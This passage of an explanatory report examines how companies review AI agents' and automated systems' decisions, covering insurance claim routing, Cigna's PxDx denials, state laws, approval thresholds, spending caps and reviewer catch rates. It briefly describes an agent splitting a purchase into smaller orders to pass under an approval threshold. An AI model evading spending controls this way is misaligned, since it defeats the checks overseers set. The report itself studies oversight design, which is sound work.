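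Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot for phone calls and planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, but it withdrew the planned cuts in August 2025. The bank said it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The staff's union said call volumes had been rising. Neither the bank nor the union attributed the reversal to wrong answers from the bot, but the case is relevant to human review because a handoff works only if someone is free to take the call.

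### When customers can act as the reviewers

Companies can reasonably defend light review by pointing out that most contacts are minor and that customers complain when something goes wrong. This defense suits the simple requests in Forrester's model, such as order tracking and opening hours. A customer who gets the wrong delivery date loses little and soon finds out, and having employees check every such answer would cost more than the mistakes do. Customers have also caught errors in practice, as Moffatt and Cursor's users did when they exposed mistakes that the companies had apparently missed.

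But customers report only errors that they can see and have a reason to mention. The customer who receives $80 instead of $40 has little reason to complain. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a broken lamp is not refundable, the customer may believe it. Moffatt discovered the mistake because the airline refused to pay what the chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had denied that bereavement fares existed, Moffatt might have paid full price and never found out. Cursor's users were developers who discussed the supposed policy in public, which customers of a lamp shop are unlikely to do.

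A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. In a later thread on Cursor's forum, *How do I contact human support for Cursor?*, a user wrote that he was eligible for a refund but an automated agent had refused it, and he asked for a person. The reply sent him back to the same email address and added that Cursor couldn't grant refunds outside its stated policy. The thread doesn't establish whether he was eligible, but if he was, he had reported the error without getting it corrected.

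The defense therefore works well for minor, obvious errors and poorly for hidden ones about money or customers' rights. A company can concentrate its audits on the second kind. Suppose that all of the shop's one-in-a-thousand false answers occur in the 3,250 monthly conversations about refunds. One refund conversation in 100 then contains a false answer, and a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample drawn from all conversations would have to be ten times as large to give the same chance. However, the auditor has to compare each answer with the order, the payment and the current policy, because a false answer may look correct in the transcript.

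## Exception-only review in insurance and finance back offices

In back offices, which process claims, invoices and loans out of customers' sight, an automatic filter usually selects the cases that go to staff, and software processes the rest without human involvement. In customer service, by contrast, a case often reaches staff because the customer asks for a person.

### How an insurance claim goes straight through

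In this invented example, a thief steals a customer's $600 bicycle, and she claims on her home insurance. She must cover the first $100 of any loss, so the insurer owes her $500.

She fills in a form and uploads the receipt and a police report (intake). A model reads the documents and records the date of the theft, the item and its price (data extraction). The software then checks whether her policy was in force on that date, whether it covers theft and how much the insurer owes (the coverage check). It also scores the claim for signs of fraud, such as a policy bought the week before. Finally, under a routing rule, the software pays her if the policy covers the loss, the fraud score is low and the amount is below a set limit. Otherwise, the claim goes to an exception queue, where an employee called a claims handler decides it.

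Now suppose the model misreads the receipt and records a price of $800. All the later checks use that figure. The policy still covers the bicycle, the customer has no suspicious history and $800 is an ordinary price, so the software pays the customer $700. A claims handler who compared the receipt with the recorded price would probably see the mistake at once, but under the routing rule she has no reason to open the claim.

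Fixed rules can handle most of these steps when the data arrive in a standard form. An AI agent can also read the customer's own description of the theft, ask her for a missing receipt and compare it with the police report. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), from the health policy nonprofit KFF, lists uses of AI by health insurers, including reviewing requests for treatment, working out how much to pay and flagging suspicious bills.

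Agents may also reduce the number of unusual claims that people see. When older software can't read a document, it refers the claim to a person, who may notice something else wrong with it. If an agent resolves the problem by itself, nobody has the chance to notice those other problems.

### Invoices and loans

An accounts department checks a supplier's invoice against the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If the online shop orders 100 lamps at $25 each and receives 90, an invoice for $2,500 doesn't match the delivery, so an employee has to sort it out. If all three records agree, the software schedules the payment. Matching works well for wrong quantities and prices because they create discrepancies between the records. It doesn't establish that the bank account on the invoice belongs to the supplier, so a fraudster who changes the account number on a genuine invoice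 could still get paid unless the shop verifies the account separately.

In consumer lending, the software decides whether to take on a new risk rather than whether the company already owes money. It verifies the applicant's identity and income, estimates how likely she is to repay, and sets an interest rate. It may refer her application to an employee if, for instance, her documents conflict. The lender discovers a bad approval when the borrower misses payments, perhaps a year later. If the lender wrongly rejects someone, it may never find out, because it has no repayments to observe.

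### Straight-through rates

The straight-through rate is the share of cases of a given kind that are completed without human involvement. Upstart, a US company whose AI models assess loans for banks and investors, publishes this rate in its quarterly reports. *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives a separate figure for home loans. The health insurer Cigna has published a rate for PxDx, a process that checks claims for common, low-cost tests and treatments.

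| Process | Type of automation | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | Fixed rules that match codes | Claims for about 50 procedures that the software pays automatically | 94% |
| Upstart, first half of 2026 | Predictive models | Loans made with no human involvement by Upstart | 91% |
| Upstart, home loans, first quarter of 2026 | Predictive models | The same, up to approval | More than 25% |

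These rates show how far companies can automate decisions without AI agents, and how much that depends on the product. Upstart's home loans need human attention far more often than its other loans. For home and auto loans, Upstart's rate covers only the steps up to approval, because local requirements and other outside constraints call for human action before the borrower receives the money. Lemonade (2026), an insurer that describes itself as AI-powered, says it processes claims "instantly", but this describes speed, not the share of claims that employees see.

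Upstart's 91% was almost unchanged from 92% a year earlier, although the number of loans grew by 60%. The figure covers only loans that customers took out, so it doesn't show how many rejected applicants had a person look at their case. About 19% of people who asked for a rate ended up with a loan, and the rest include people Upstart turned down and people who declined an offer. Cigna's 94% likewise describes payments, and a lawsuit concerns what happens to the other 6%.

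### What the filter misses

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and its software gets 3% of them wrong. The software processes 60% of the claims without human review and refers the rest to staff, including 70% of the ones it got wrong. These figures are invented.

| | Claims | Wrong claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to staff | 40,000 | 2,100 | 5.25% |
| Processed straight through | 60,000 | 900 | 1.5% |
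| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

This filter is useful, because staff would see only about 1,200 of the errors if the insurer referred 40,000 claims at random. But 900 wrong claims still go through without review, however carefully staff check the referred ones. If staff also miss half of the errors in those, another 1,050 get through, for a total of 1,950.

The insurer can't learn about the 900 errors from its exception queue, because none of them are in it. An employee could audit a random 2% of the 60,000 claims processed straight through. She would check 1,200 claims and find about 18 errors, if she recognized every error she saw. She could then estimate only that the 60,000 claims probably contain between about 530 and 1,400 errors. That rules out an error rate of 5%, but not 1% or 2%. She would have to audit four times as many claims to cut the range roughly in half.

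The insurer can also use the audit to estimate what share of errors the filter catches, but the estimate will be too low if staff miss errors in the referred claims. If they find only 1,050 of the 2,100 errors there, and the insurer estimates from the audit that the unseen claims contain another 900, the filter will appear to catch 1,050 of 1,950 errors, or 54%, instead of 70%.

### Wrong payments and wrong denials

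When the software pays $700 for a $600 bicycle, the insurer loses $200, so it has a financial reason to improve the filter. Fraud checks are also designed to catch this kind of loss. If the model instead misreads the date of the theft and denies the claim because the policy supposedly hadn't started yet, the customer loses $500 and the insurer saves it. The insurer's costs then look better than they should, and unless the customer objects, nobody may look at the claim again.

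An insurer can also pay too little. Health insurers sometimes "downcode" a claim, paying for a simpler service than the one the doctor billed. In an August 2025 letter to Cigna, the American Medical Association (AMA) opposed software that downcodes claims based on diagnosis codes or other claims data without a complete review of the medical record. A downcoded claim may count as automatically paid in a straight-through rate, even if the insurer pays the doctor less than it owes.

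Automatic approval and automatic denial need different safeguards. An insurer bears most of the cost when it overpays, but when it denies claims without human review, it relies on customers to find its errors, and they may not appeal.

### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known case of automated denials involves older software rather than AI agents. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from the health insurer Cigna about software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The software checked whether the diagnosis on a doctor's bill was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

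Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A doctor nominally reviewed every denial. But if the former employees' account is right, the doctors could catch almost none of the errors, because they didn't see the patient's medical history.

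The software also changed which claims Cigna found worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars. For a cheap test, Cigna spent less by paying the claim. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for this test without review, and it estimated that the change would produce over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Having a nurse and a doctor review each claim could have cost more than that, so the expense of human review had protected patients with small claims from denials.

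Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the denials were wrong and that patients with a good case were no more likely to appeal than others. Patients would then appeal 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials, and the other 28,500 would stand.

Appeals can also be slow. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, a reason that could apply to almost anyone taking the test for the first time. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

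Cigna called the story riddled with errors. It said PxDx speeds up payment and never denies anyone care, because it applies only after treatment. It also said the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a denied service. Cigna added that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match.

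Several of these points are compatible with ProPublica's account, because a process can pay nearly all claims quickly and still produce a very large number of poorly reviewed denials. If the 94% payment rate also applied in those two months and Cigna denied all the remaining claims, 300,000 denials would mean that PxDx handled about five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them automatically. The main conflict is over whether the doctors reviewed anything. Cigna hasn't publicly explained how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds, and Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

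Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss in March 2025 and denied the rest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He found that none of the plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for denied benefits, but he allowed them to try again. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025) reports that three of them lacked standing to sue over PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that it hadn't been involved in their denials and they offered no contrary evidence.

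Drozd let another claim continue, which alleged that Cigna had breached its duty to the plans' members. Cigna's plan required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement, but Drozd rejected a reading of the plan that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage, a judge asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so Drozd didn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

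The two sides were still taking testimony in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a court filing about the schedule. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed October 29, 2026, as the date for the remaining plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

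### Laws that require a clinician to decide

More than a dozen US states have rules restricting automated denials in health insurance, including seven that passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The new laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama took effect that year. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start on January 1, 2027, and the one in Illinois starts a year later.

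The law firm Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) describes the usual design of laws on AI in coverage decisions. AI may not deny, delay or change care unless a health professional in the relevant field has reviewed and approved the decision, but insurers may still approve requests automatically. A sponsor of Colorado's law, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, says AI can speed up approvals but "cannot be used exclusively to deny coverage". In effect, these laws make every proposed denial an exception that a person must review. If an insurer should approve 85% of requests, it can lawfully process more than 85% without human review only by approving some it should deny.

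How much the laws improve review depends on what the clinician has to do. Nebraska's law, as summarized in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), prohibits using AI output as the sole basis for a denial. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* describes a similar rule in Alabama. An insurer might argue that a clinician's quick signature satisfies such a rule.

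Utah's law is harder to satisfy that way because the person who denies a request must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Georgia requires a "clinical peer" to take part in the review. An Oklahoma bill would require a qualified person to review each decision, but not to exercise independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Indiana's 2026 law on downcoding requires a person to review the patient's medical record before an insurer can downcode a claim on medical grounds using only an automated tool.

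The laws also differ in which software they cover. Cigna says PxDx involves no AI, algorithms or machine learning, although most programmers would call matching codes against a list a simple algorithm. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). If PxDx isn't AI, a law that restricts only AI wouldn't apply to it. Indiana avoids this problem by covering any automated process, and Arizona by prohibiting denials based solely on any source other than a health care provider's review.

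The rules described for Iowa and Utah concern prior authorization, in which a patient or doctor asks the insurer to approve treatment in advance. PxDx is used after treatment, so those rules might not cover a similar process. Arizona's law covers both claims and prior authorization. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, when prior authorization is denied on medical grounds, a licensed medical director must issue the denial in writing and explain it.

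### What insurance supervisors can see

State insurance departments enforce many of these rules. In 2023, Maryland's department told ProPublica that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires objective and flexible review, if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. Maryland has since required insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making an adverse decision, according to the AMA. The state can also inspect and audit the AI tools.

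From January 2027, Utah's insurers must tell the Insurance Department whether they use AI to review authorization requests. The Oklahoma bill would let the state's insurance commissioner audit insurers' use of AI at any time, and two Pennsylvania bills would require an annual compliance statement.

Whether an insurer used AI is useful to know but reveals little about the quality of the human check. A supervisor could learn more from the average time per denial, the share of proposed denials that clinicians reversed, and an independent check of a random sample.

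These laws and reporting duties concern health insurance, so they don't govern how a lender or an accounts department supervises an agent. They may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding most state regulation of AI. WUSF reports that both Republican and Democratic states have resisted.

### When exception-only review works

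Companies have a good argument for exception-only review, which is that it directs scarce attention to the cases that need it most. Suppose that the insurer's staff have 10,000 hours a year for its 100,000 claims. If they review every claim, they have six minutes for each. If they review only the 40,000 that the filter refers, they have 15. Let f be the share of errors that the filter refers, and let the two catch rates be those for a long and a short review. Exception-only review stops more errors if

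f × catch rate in 15 minutes > catch rate in six minutes.

If staff catch 35% of errors when they spend six minutes on each case, full review catches 1,050 of the 3,000. If the filter flags 70% of the errors (f = 70%), exception-only review catches more than that as long as staff find over half of the flagged errors in 15 minutes per case. This seems plausible if the extra time lets them read the original documents. If the filter is no better than chance (f = 40%), they would have to find more than 87.5%. A company that hasn't measured f therefore can't know whether exception-only review would catch more errors than full review.

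Random audits make that measurement possible. Checking 1,200 claims for 15 minutes each takes 300 hours, or only 3% of the staff's time. As in customer service, the auditor has to start from the original documents. Denials need their own sample, like the shop's refund conversations, because if 5% of all claims end in denial, a general sample of 1,200 will include only about 60 denials.

Appeals can also provide feedback if the company uses them to look for similar errors. When a reviewer overturns a denial like van Terheyden's, the insurer could check every other claim it denied for the same reason. However, a low number of appeals doesn't prove that the insurer's decisions are accurate.

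A lender gets its feedback more slowly. In mid-2026, Upstart was still forecasting that loans made in 2023 would earn less than their target. Repayments can reveal bad approvals, but to measure wrong rejections, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, which may be why a lender would be reluctant to run the test.

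Commercial pressure can also weaken a good filter. Upstart tells investors that its share of fully automated loans helps drive its profit margin and efficiency. Such gains give a company a reason to raise its straight-through rate, which it can do by improving its software or by making its filter less sensitive. Suppose the insurer loosens its filter, which then refers 20,000 claims instead of 40,000 and catches 45% of the errors instead of 70%. The straight-through rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of missed errors rises from 900 to 1,650. Unless the insurer audits the claims it processes automatically, its managers will see only the higher straight-through rate.

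## Approval limits set by amount and reversibility

In the bicycle example, the insurer's software paid claims below an approval threshold and sent larger ones to a claims handler. With a threshold, staff review the payments where a mistake would cost the most. To choose the threshold well, a company needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, how many of them a reviewer would catch, and how much of a mistaken payment it could get back.

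### Five levels of permission

A company can give each kind of action one of five levels of permission. The online shop might set up its refund agent like this:

| Permission | Example | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Look up an order | Nothing |
| Run and log | Add a note to a customer's file | Read the log if a problem comes up |
| Run with later audit | Refund up to $250 | Check a random sample |
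| Ask first | Refund more than $250 | Approve or reject before money moves |
| Forbidden | Change the shop's bank account | Make the change themselves |

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, uses similar levels for its own IT requests. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) includes it as a case study. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

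Engineers therefore approve or carry out 40% of requests. Dayos sells the platform that the agent runs on, and it doesn't report how many errors its engineers or auditors found. In the automated 60%, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal. She can tell whether her new password works, but she isn't an independent check on whether she should have the access she requested.

Other companies base their limits on different criteria. The pharmaceutical company MSD assigns each agent to one of five levels, and agents with more freedom need more review before employees can use them. By default, MSD also lets agents that come with outside software work only within that software. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. Staff must validate each memo, and the agents cannot make credit or risk decisions. Limits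 on coding agents usually depend on where an action takes place, as with Codex's sandbox.

### Spending limits for agents

Companies have long limited employee spending with controls such as a cap on each card purchase, a monthly budget and a list of approved suppliers. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical specification for agents that buy things, includes the same three controls. According to AP2, working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, will continue standardizing the protocol.

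AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorize a purchase. The user can approve the finished order, or sign limits in advance and let the agent buy on its own. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits the user can set, which include the size of each payment, the total across repeated payments, how often the agent may pay, whom it may pay and between which dates. In one sample, the agent may spend up to $200 at a single merchant within the next hour. That amount is an example, because AP2 defines the types of limit and leaves the figures to the user.

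The documentation also shows how a limit can go wrong. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one sample gives "100.50". Software that read this as cents would cap payments at about a dollar. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone enters 20,000 to mean cents and the software reads it as dollars, the cap rises from $200 to $20,000.

IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, a rule companies also apply to people. An employee who may spend $500, for example, could not authorize an agent to spend $5,000. She could still start ten agents with $500 each, so the company also needs a limit on her agents' total spending.

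Employee spending limits don't transfer directly to agents, mainly because agents act faster. An employee with a limit of $200 per purchase may make five purchases in a day, and she would probably notice if she repeated an order. An agent can place hundreds of orders in an hour, so a cap on each purchase, which may be enough for the employee, does little to restrict the agent's total spending.

### When an approval pays for itself

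A company can calculate roughly where its threshold should be. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, d the catch rate, L the loss the company can't recover if the error gets through, and r the cost of one review. On average, a review saves p × d × L, so approval pays when

p × d × L > r.

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the threshold:

L > r / (p × d).

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the payments they check, and each review costs $3. The threshold for review is then a potential loss of $3 / (0.02 × 0.6) = $250. Reviewing 1,000 payments at that threshold would cost $3,000. Reviewers would catch 12 of the 20 errors and save 12 × $250 = $3,000, so the company would break even.

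If the catch rate falls to 15%, the reviewers catch three of the 20 errors, and the threshold rises to $1,000. A rate that low is plausible for hurried approvals, since testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. Reviewing payments between $250 and $1,000 in this way now costs more than it saves, but the payments are no safer than before, so the company should first try to improve the review. If it can't, it may need another safeguard or may have to stop the agent from making such payments.

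L is usually smaller than the payment. If the company can recover 80% of a mistaken payment, it loses $250 on a payment of $1,250. A $1,250 threshold would therefore suit a regular supplier that can deduct an overpayment from its next invoice. A transfer to a stranger may be impossible to recover, so its threshold should stay at $250. For the broken lamp, the shop stands to lose $40, and a $3 review would save an average of 48 cents, so by this calculation the shop should let the agent issue the refund alone.

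Reviews also cost money when the reviewer rejects correct payments. If she wrongly rejects 1% of them, and each of these rejections costs $50 in apologies and extra work, the average cost of a review rises by about 49 cents and the threshold rises from $250 to about $291.

### When the threshold is not enough

The formula applies to one payment at a time. An agent that places 300 orders of $200 overnight spends $60,000 without any order reaching a $250 threshold. A cumulative cap prevents this. With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent would need approval after ten orders. The budget in AP2 is cumulative, because the software that checks a payment must add it to what the agent has already spent under the same authorization.

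An agent can also get past a threshold by splitting a payment. If orders above $250 need approval, an agent that needs $900 worth of packing tape will get it sooner by placing four orders of $225. It may do this without intending to avoid the check, simply because small orders go through and large ones stall. AP2 makes splitting harder by forbidding an agent to use one authorization for several different purchases.

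Another remedy is to add up payments to the same supplier. Dakota, a payments provider, caps both what an agent pays each payee and what it spends in total over a given period. Payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made count toward these caps. The overall cap matters because an agent could stay under the limit for every supplier and still overspend in total. If someone changes the rule on whom the agent may pay, Dakota requires an overall cap and keeps counting earlier spending, so the change doesn't reset the agent's budget.

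Errors may also come all at once. Suppose that an update makes the refund tool leave out the amount, and 5,000 customers each receive $40 too much. The shop loses $200,000, although each refund was far below the threshold. Here, catching one error is worth much more than $40 because it exposes the fault behind all the others. The shop could therefore require approval for the first 20 refunds after any change to the agent or its tools. Even if the reviewer has only a 15% chance of noticing the error each time, the chance that she notices it at least once is

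1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96%.

These 20 reviews cost $60. The calculation assumes that each refund gives her a separate chance to notice, but if her screen doesn't show the amount, she will probably miss all 20. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout and approval for unusual behavior, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The shop could similarly pause all refunds when the day's total reaches twice its normal level.

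A delay before execution gives people time to stop an error they missed at first. If the shop holds refunds for a day, an employee who discovers the fault can cancel any refunds still pending. AP2 could support such a delay because a user can set the earliest date for a payment, but a payment with no date goes out immediately. A delay helps only if someone checks the pending payments, and it makes honest customers wait for their money.

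Some harms, such as an agent sending a patient's test results to the wrong person, can only be given an arbitrary dollar value. For these, it is better to set permissions by the type of action, whatever the amount. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for changes to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and actions that could make the company liable.

Undoing an action in software may not undo the harm it caused. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, and an administrator can remove someone's access in seconds. But an employee mistakenly given access to salary records may already have read them. A bank can unfreeze an account as soon as it notices an error, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Before treating an action as reversible, a company should ask what could happen between the error and its correction. It can also warn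 people before the action takes effect and give them a quick way to object.

A company with a new agent doesn't know p. It can start by requiring approval for every payment and counting how often reviewers correctly reject one, which gives the p × d that the formula needs. If reviewers find no errors in 300 payments, p × d is probably below 1%, which puts the threshold at $300 or more. But if reviewers catch only 15% of errors, nearly 7% of the payments could still be wrong. To learn whether the agent is accurate or the reviewers are missing its errors, the company needs to plant errors to measure d or carefully audit a sample of payments to measure p.

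### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The formula is more useful if p can vary from case to case. With the same reviewers, a refund with a 10% chance of being wrong would need approval above $50, and one with a 0.5% chance only above $1,000. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use an agent's own confidence to decide which cases a person should see. Most of these researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

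The READY method searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy on cases not used in the search. In each of the 750 clinical audits used to try the method, an AI system read a patient's record, answered a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. The policy accepted answers with confidence above a cutoff and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

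Let c be the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

c × a + (1 − c) × h.

A higher cutoff sends more cases to people, which costs more, but the answers left to the system are usually more likely to be right. Chatrath and colleagues chose a cutoff for each of 16 systems using half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. A system passed if the test showed with 95% confidence that the arrangement was at least 76% reliable. The table gives six of the results.

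| System | Accuracy with no review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest h that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
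| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. About 84% of Sonnet 5's answers accepted without review were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's. A company that compared only accuracy scores would have missed the difference in labor costs.

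GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but it was the only one of the 16 to fail the test on new cases. A cutoff that barely works on the cases used to choose it often falls short on others, so Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with this margin and only 46% without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only because a person reviewed every case. Its confidence scores took only five values, and none worked as a cutoff.

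The paper is better evidence about the AI systems than about the human review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, but no one reviewed those cases in the test. If the true share were 88%, GPT-5.6-Luna would fail. The target is also low, allowing nearly a quarter of audits to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases.

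Confidence scores are also of limited use for warning of errors. Even the best system on this measure gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The clinical test counts every error equally, so a company that handles payments would still need to consider the amount.

### What Singapore's guidance leaves open

IMDA advises companies to consider requiring human approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, actions that are unusual for the agent, and actions the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount. It doesn't suggest amounts or explain how to calculate them. It lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, which, taken literally, would require a person to approve every $40 refund. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined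 amount, and acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. A company therefore still has to decide which payments are large enough to need approval, and the formula gives it a starting point.

IMDA says an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, and that a reviewer may need to edit an agent's plan rather than just accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, a company can require the reviewer to write down her reasons. This might make her more careful, but it also takes time. If the extra time doubles the cost of a review from $3 to $6, her catch rate would also have to double to keep the threshold from rising. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors could conceivably do this, but one who already catches 60% can't.

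Permissions can also change as a company learns more about its agent. As safeguards improve, Dayos plans to reconsider the 10% of requests that its agent is not allowed to handle. A good record under prior approval is a sensible reason to give an agent more freedom, but once the approvals stop, the company no longer gets the evidence they provided. An action that no longer needs approval should therefore move to the level with later audits rather than straight to running freely.

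### Whether companies enforce their limits

A limit is much weaker if it exists only in the agent's instructions. The shop could tell its agent never to refund more than $250, but the agent may misunderstand or lose track of the instruction. If the refund tool rejects larger amounts, the agent can't exceed the limit through that tool. IMDA prefers this kind of fixed control, and AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check payments. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a broader version, in which separate software enforces a written specification of what agents may do and where they must wait for a person. They have built a prototype, which shows how such enforcement could work but not how common it is.

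A payment system may also record a limit without enforcing it. Farigate, which sells software that checks agents' actions, saves AP2's budget and frequency limits as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcing them as a future feature. An agent's purchases could therefore exceed the budget the user signed unless another company in the payment chain stops them. Farigate is a small vendor, and its documentation doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

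There is little evidence on how many companies enforce tiered limits. In Zapier's survey, 30% of executives said that people approve only high-stakes actions, but Zapier didn't check whether the companies' software imposed that rule. Deloitte found that about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance for agents, which suggests that many have no clear tiers to enforce. In its usage records, Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible but didn't report how many of those a person had approved.

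The named deployments are more informative, but the accounts come from the companies themselves. MSD was still building the software to enforce its rules while agents run, and planned to finish it before allowing the highest levels of autonomy. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent with permissive default settings, IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the controls stop them. The shop could request a $300 refund, then three $100 refunds on the same order, and see which ones wait for approval. Dayos, MSD and OCBC don't report results from such a test.

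## How much a reviewer can check and catch

A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking an agent's work, at five minutes per item, gets through 72 items. If the agent produces 3,600 items a day, the company needs 50 such reviewers to check them all. A single reviewer would have six seconds for each item.

If she spends five minutes on each item, she sees only 2% of them, so about 98% of the errors get through even if she catches every error in the items she checks. Skimming every item for six seconds works better only if she can catch more than 2% of the errors at that speed. She probably can if the errors are glaring, such as a refund ten times the usual size, but not if she has to compare each payment with a customer's message. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means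 to do it.

### When one item is a long chain of actions

The workload is heavier when each item is a whole session of agent work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents took 355,942 actions, an average of 61 per session. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a session has about five seconds for each action. The table shows how many reviewers 3,600 such sessions a day would need.

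| What the reviewer checks | Average time per session | Sessions per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible commands only, five minutes each | 1 minute | 367 | 10 |
| The session as a whole | 5 minutes | 72 | 50 |
| Every action, 10 seconds each | 10 minutes | 35 | 102 |
| Every action, one minute each | 61 minutes | 6 | 610 |
| Every action, five minutes each | 5 hours | 1 | 3,050 |

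The top row requires little review because only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting folders. Checking only those commands could prevent some of the worst accidents, but it wouldn't find ordinary mistakes in the code. The bottom rows may still be too optimistic, because a reviewer often can't judge an action without context. For example, a reviewer would notice that an $80 refund is wrong only if they had also read that one of the two lamps arrived intact.

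### How many hidden defects people found

*Looks Fine to Me* directly measures how often people catch defects in an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

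Reviewers rarely realized they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

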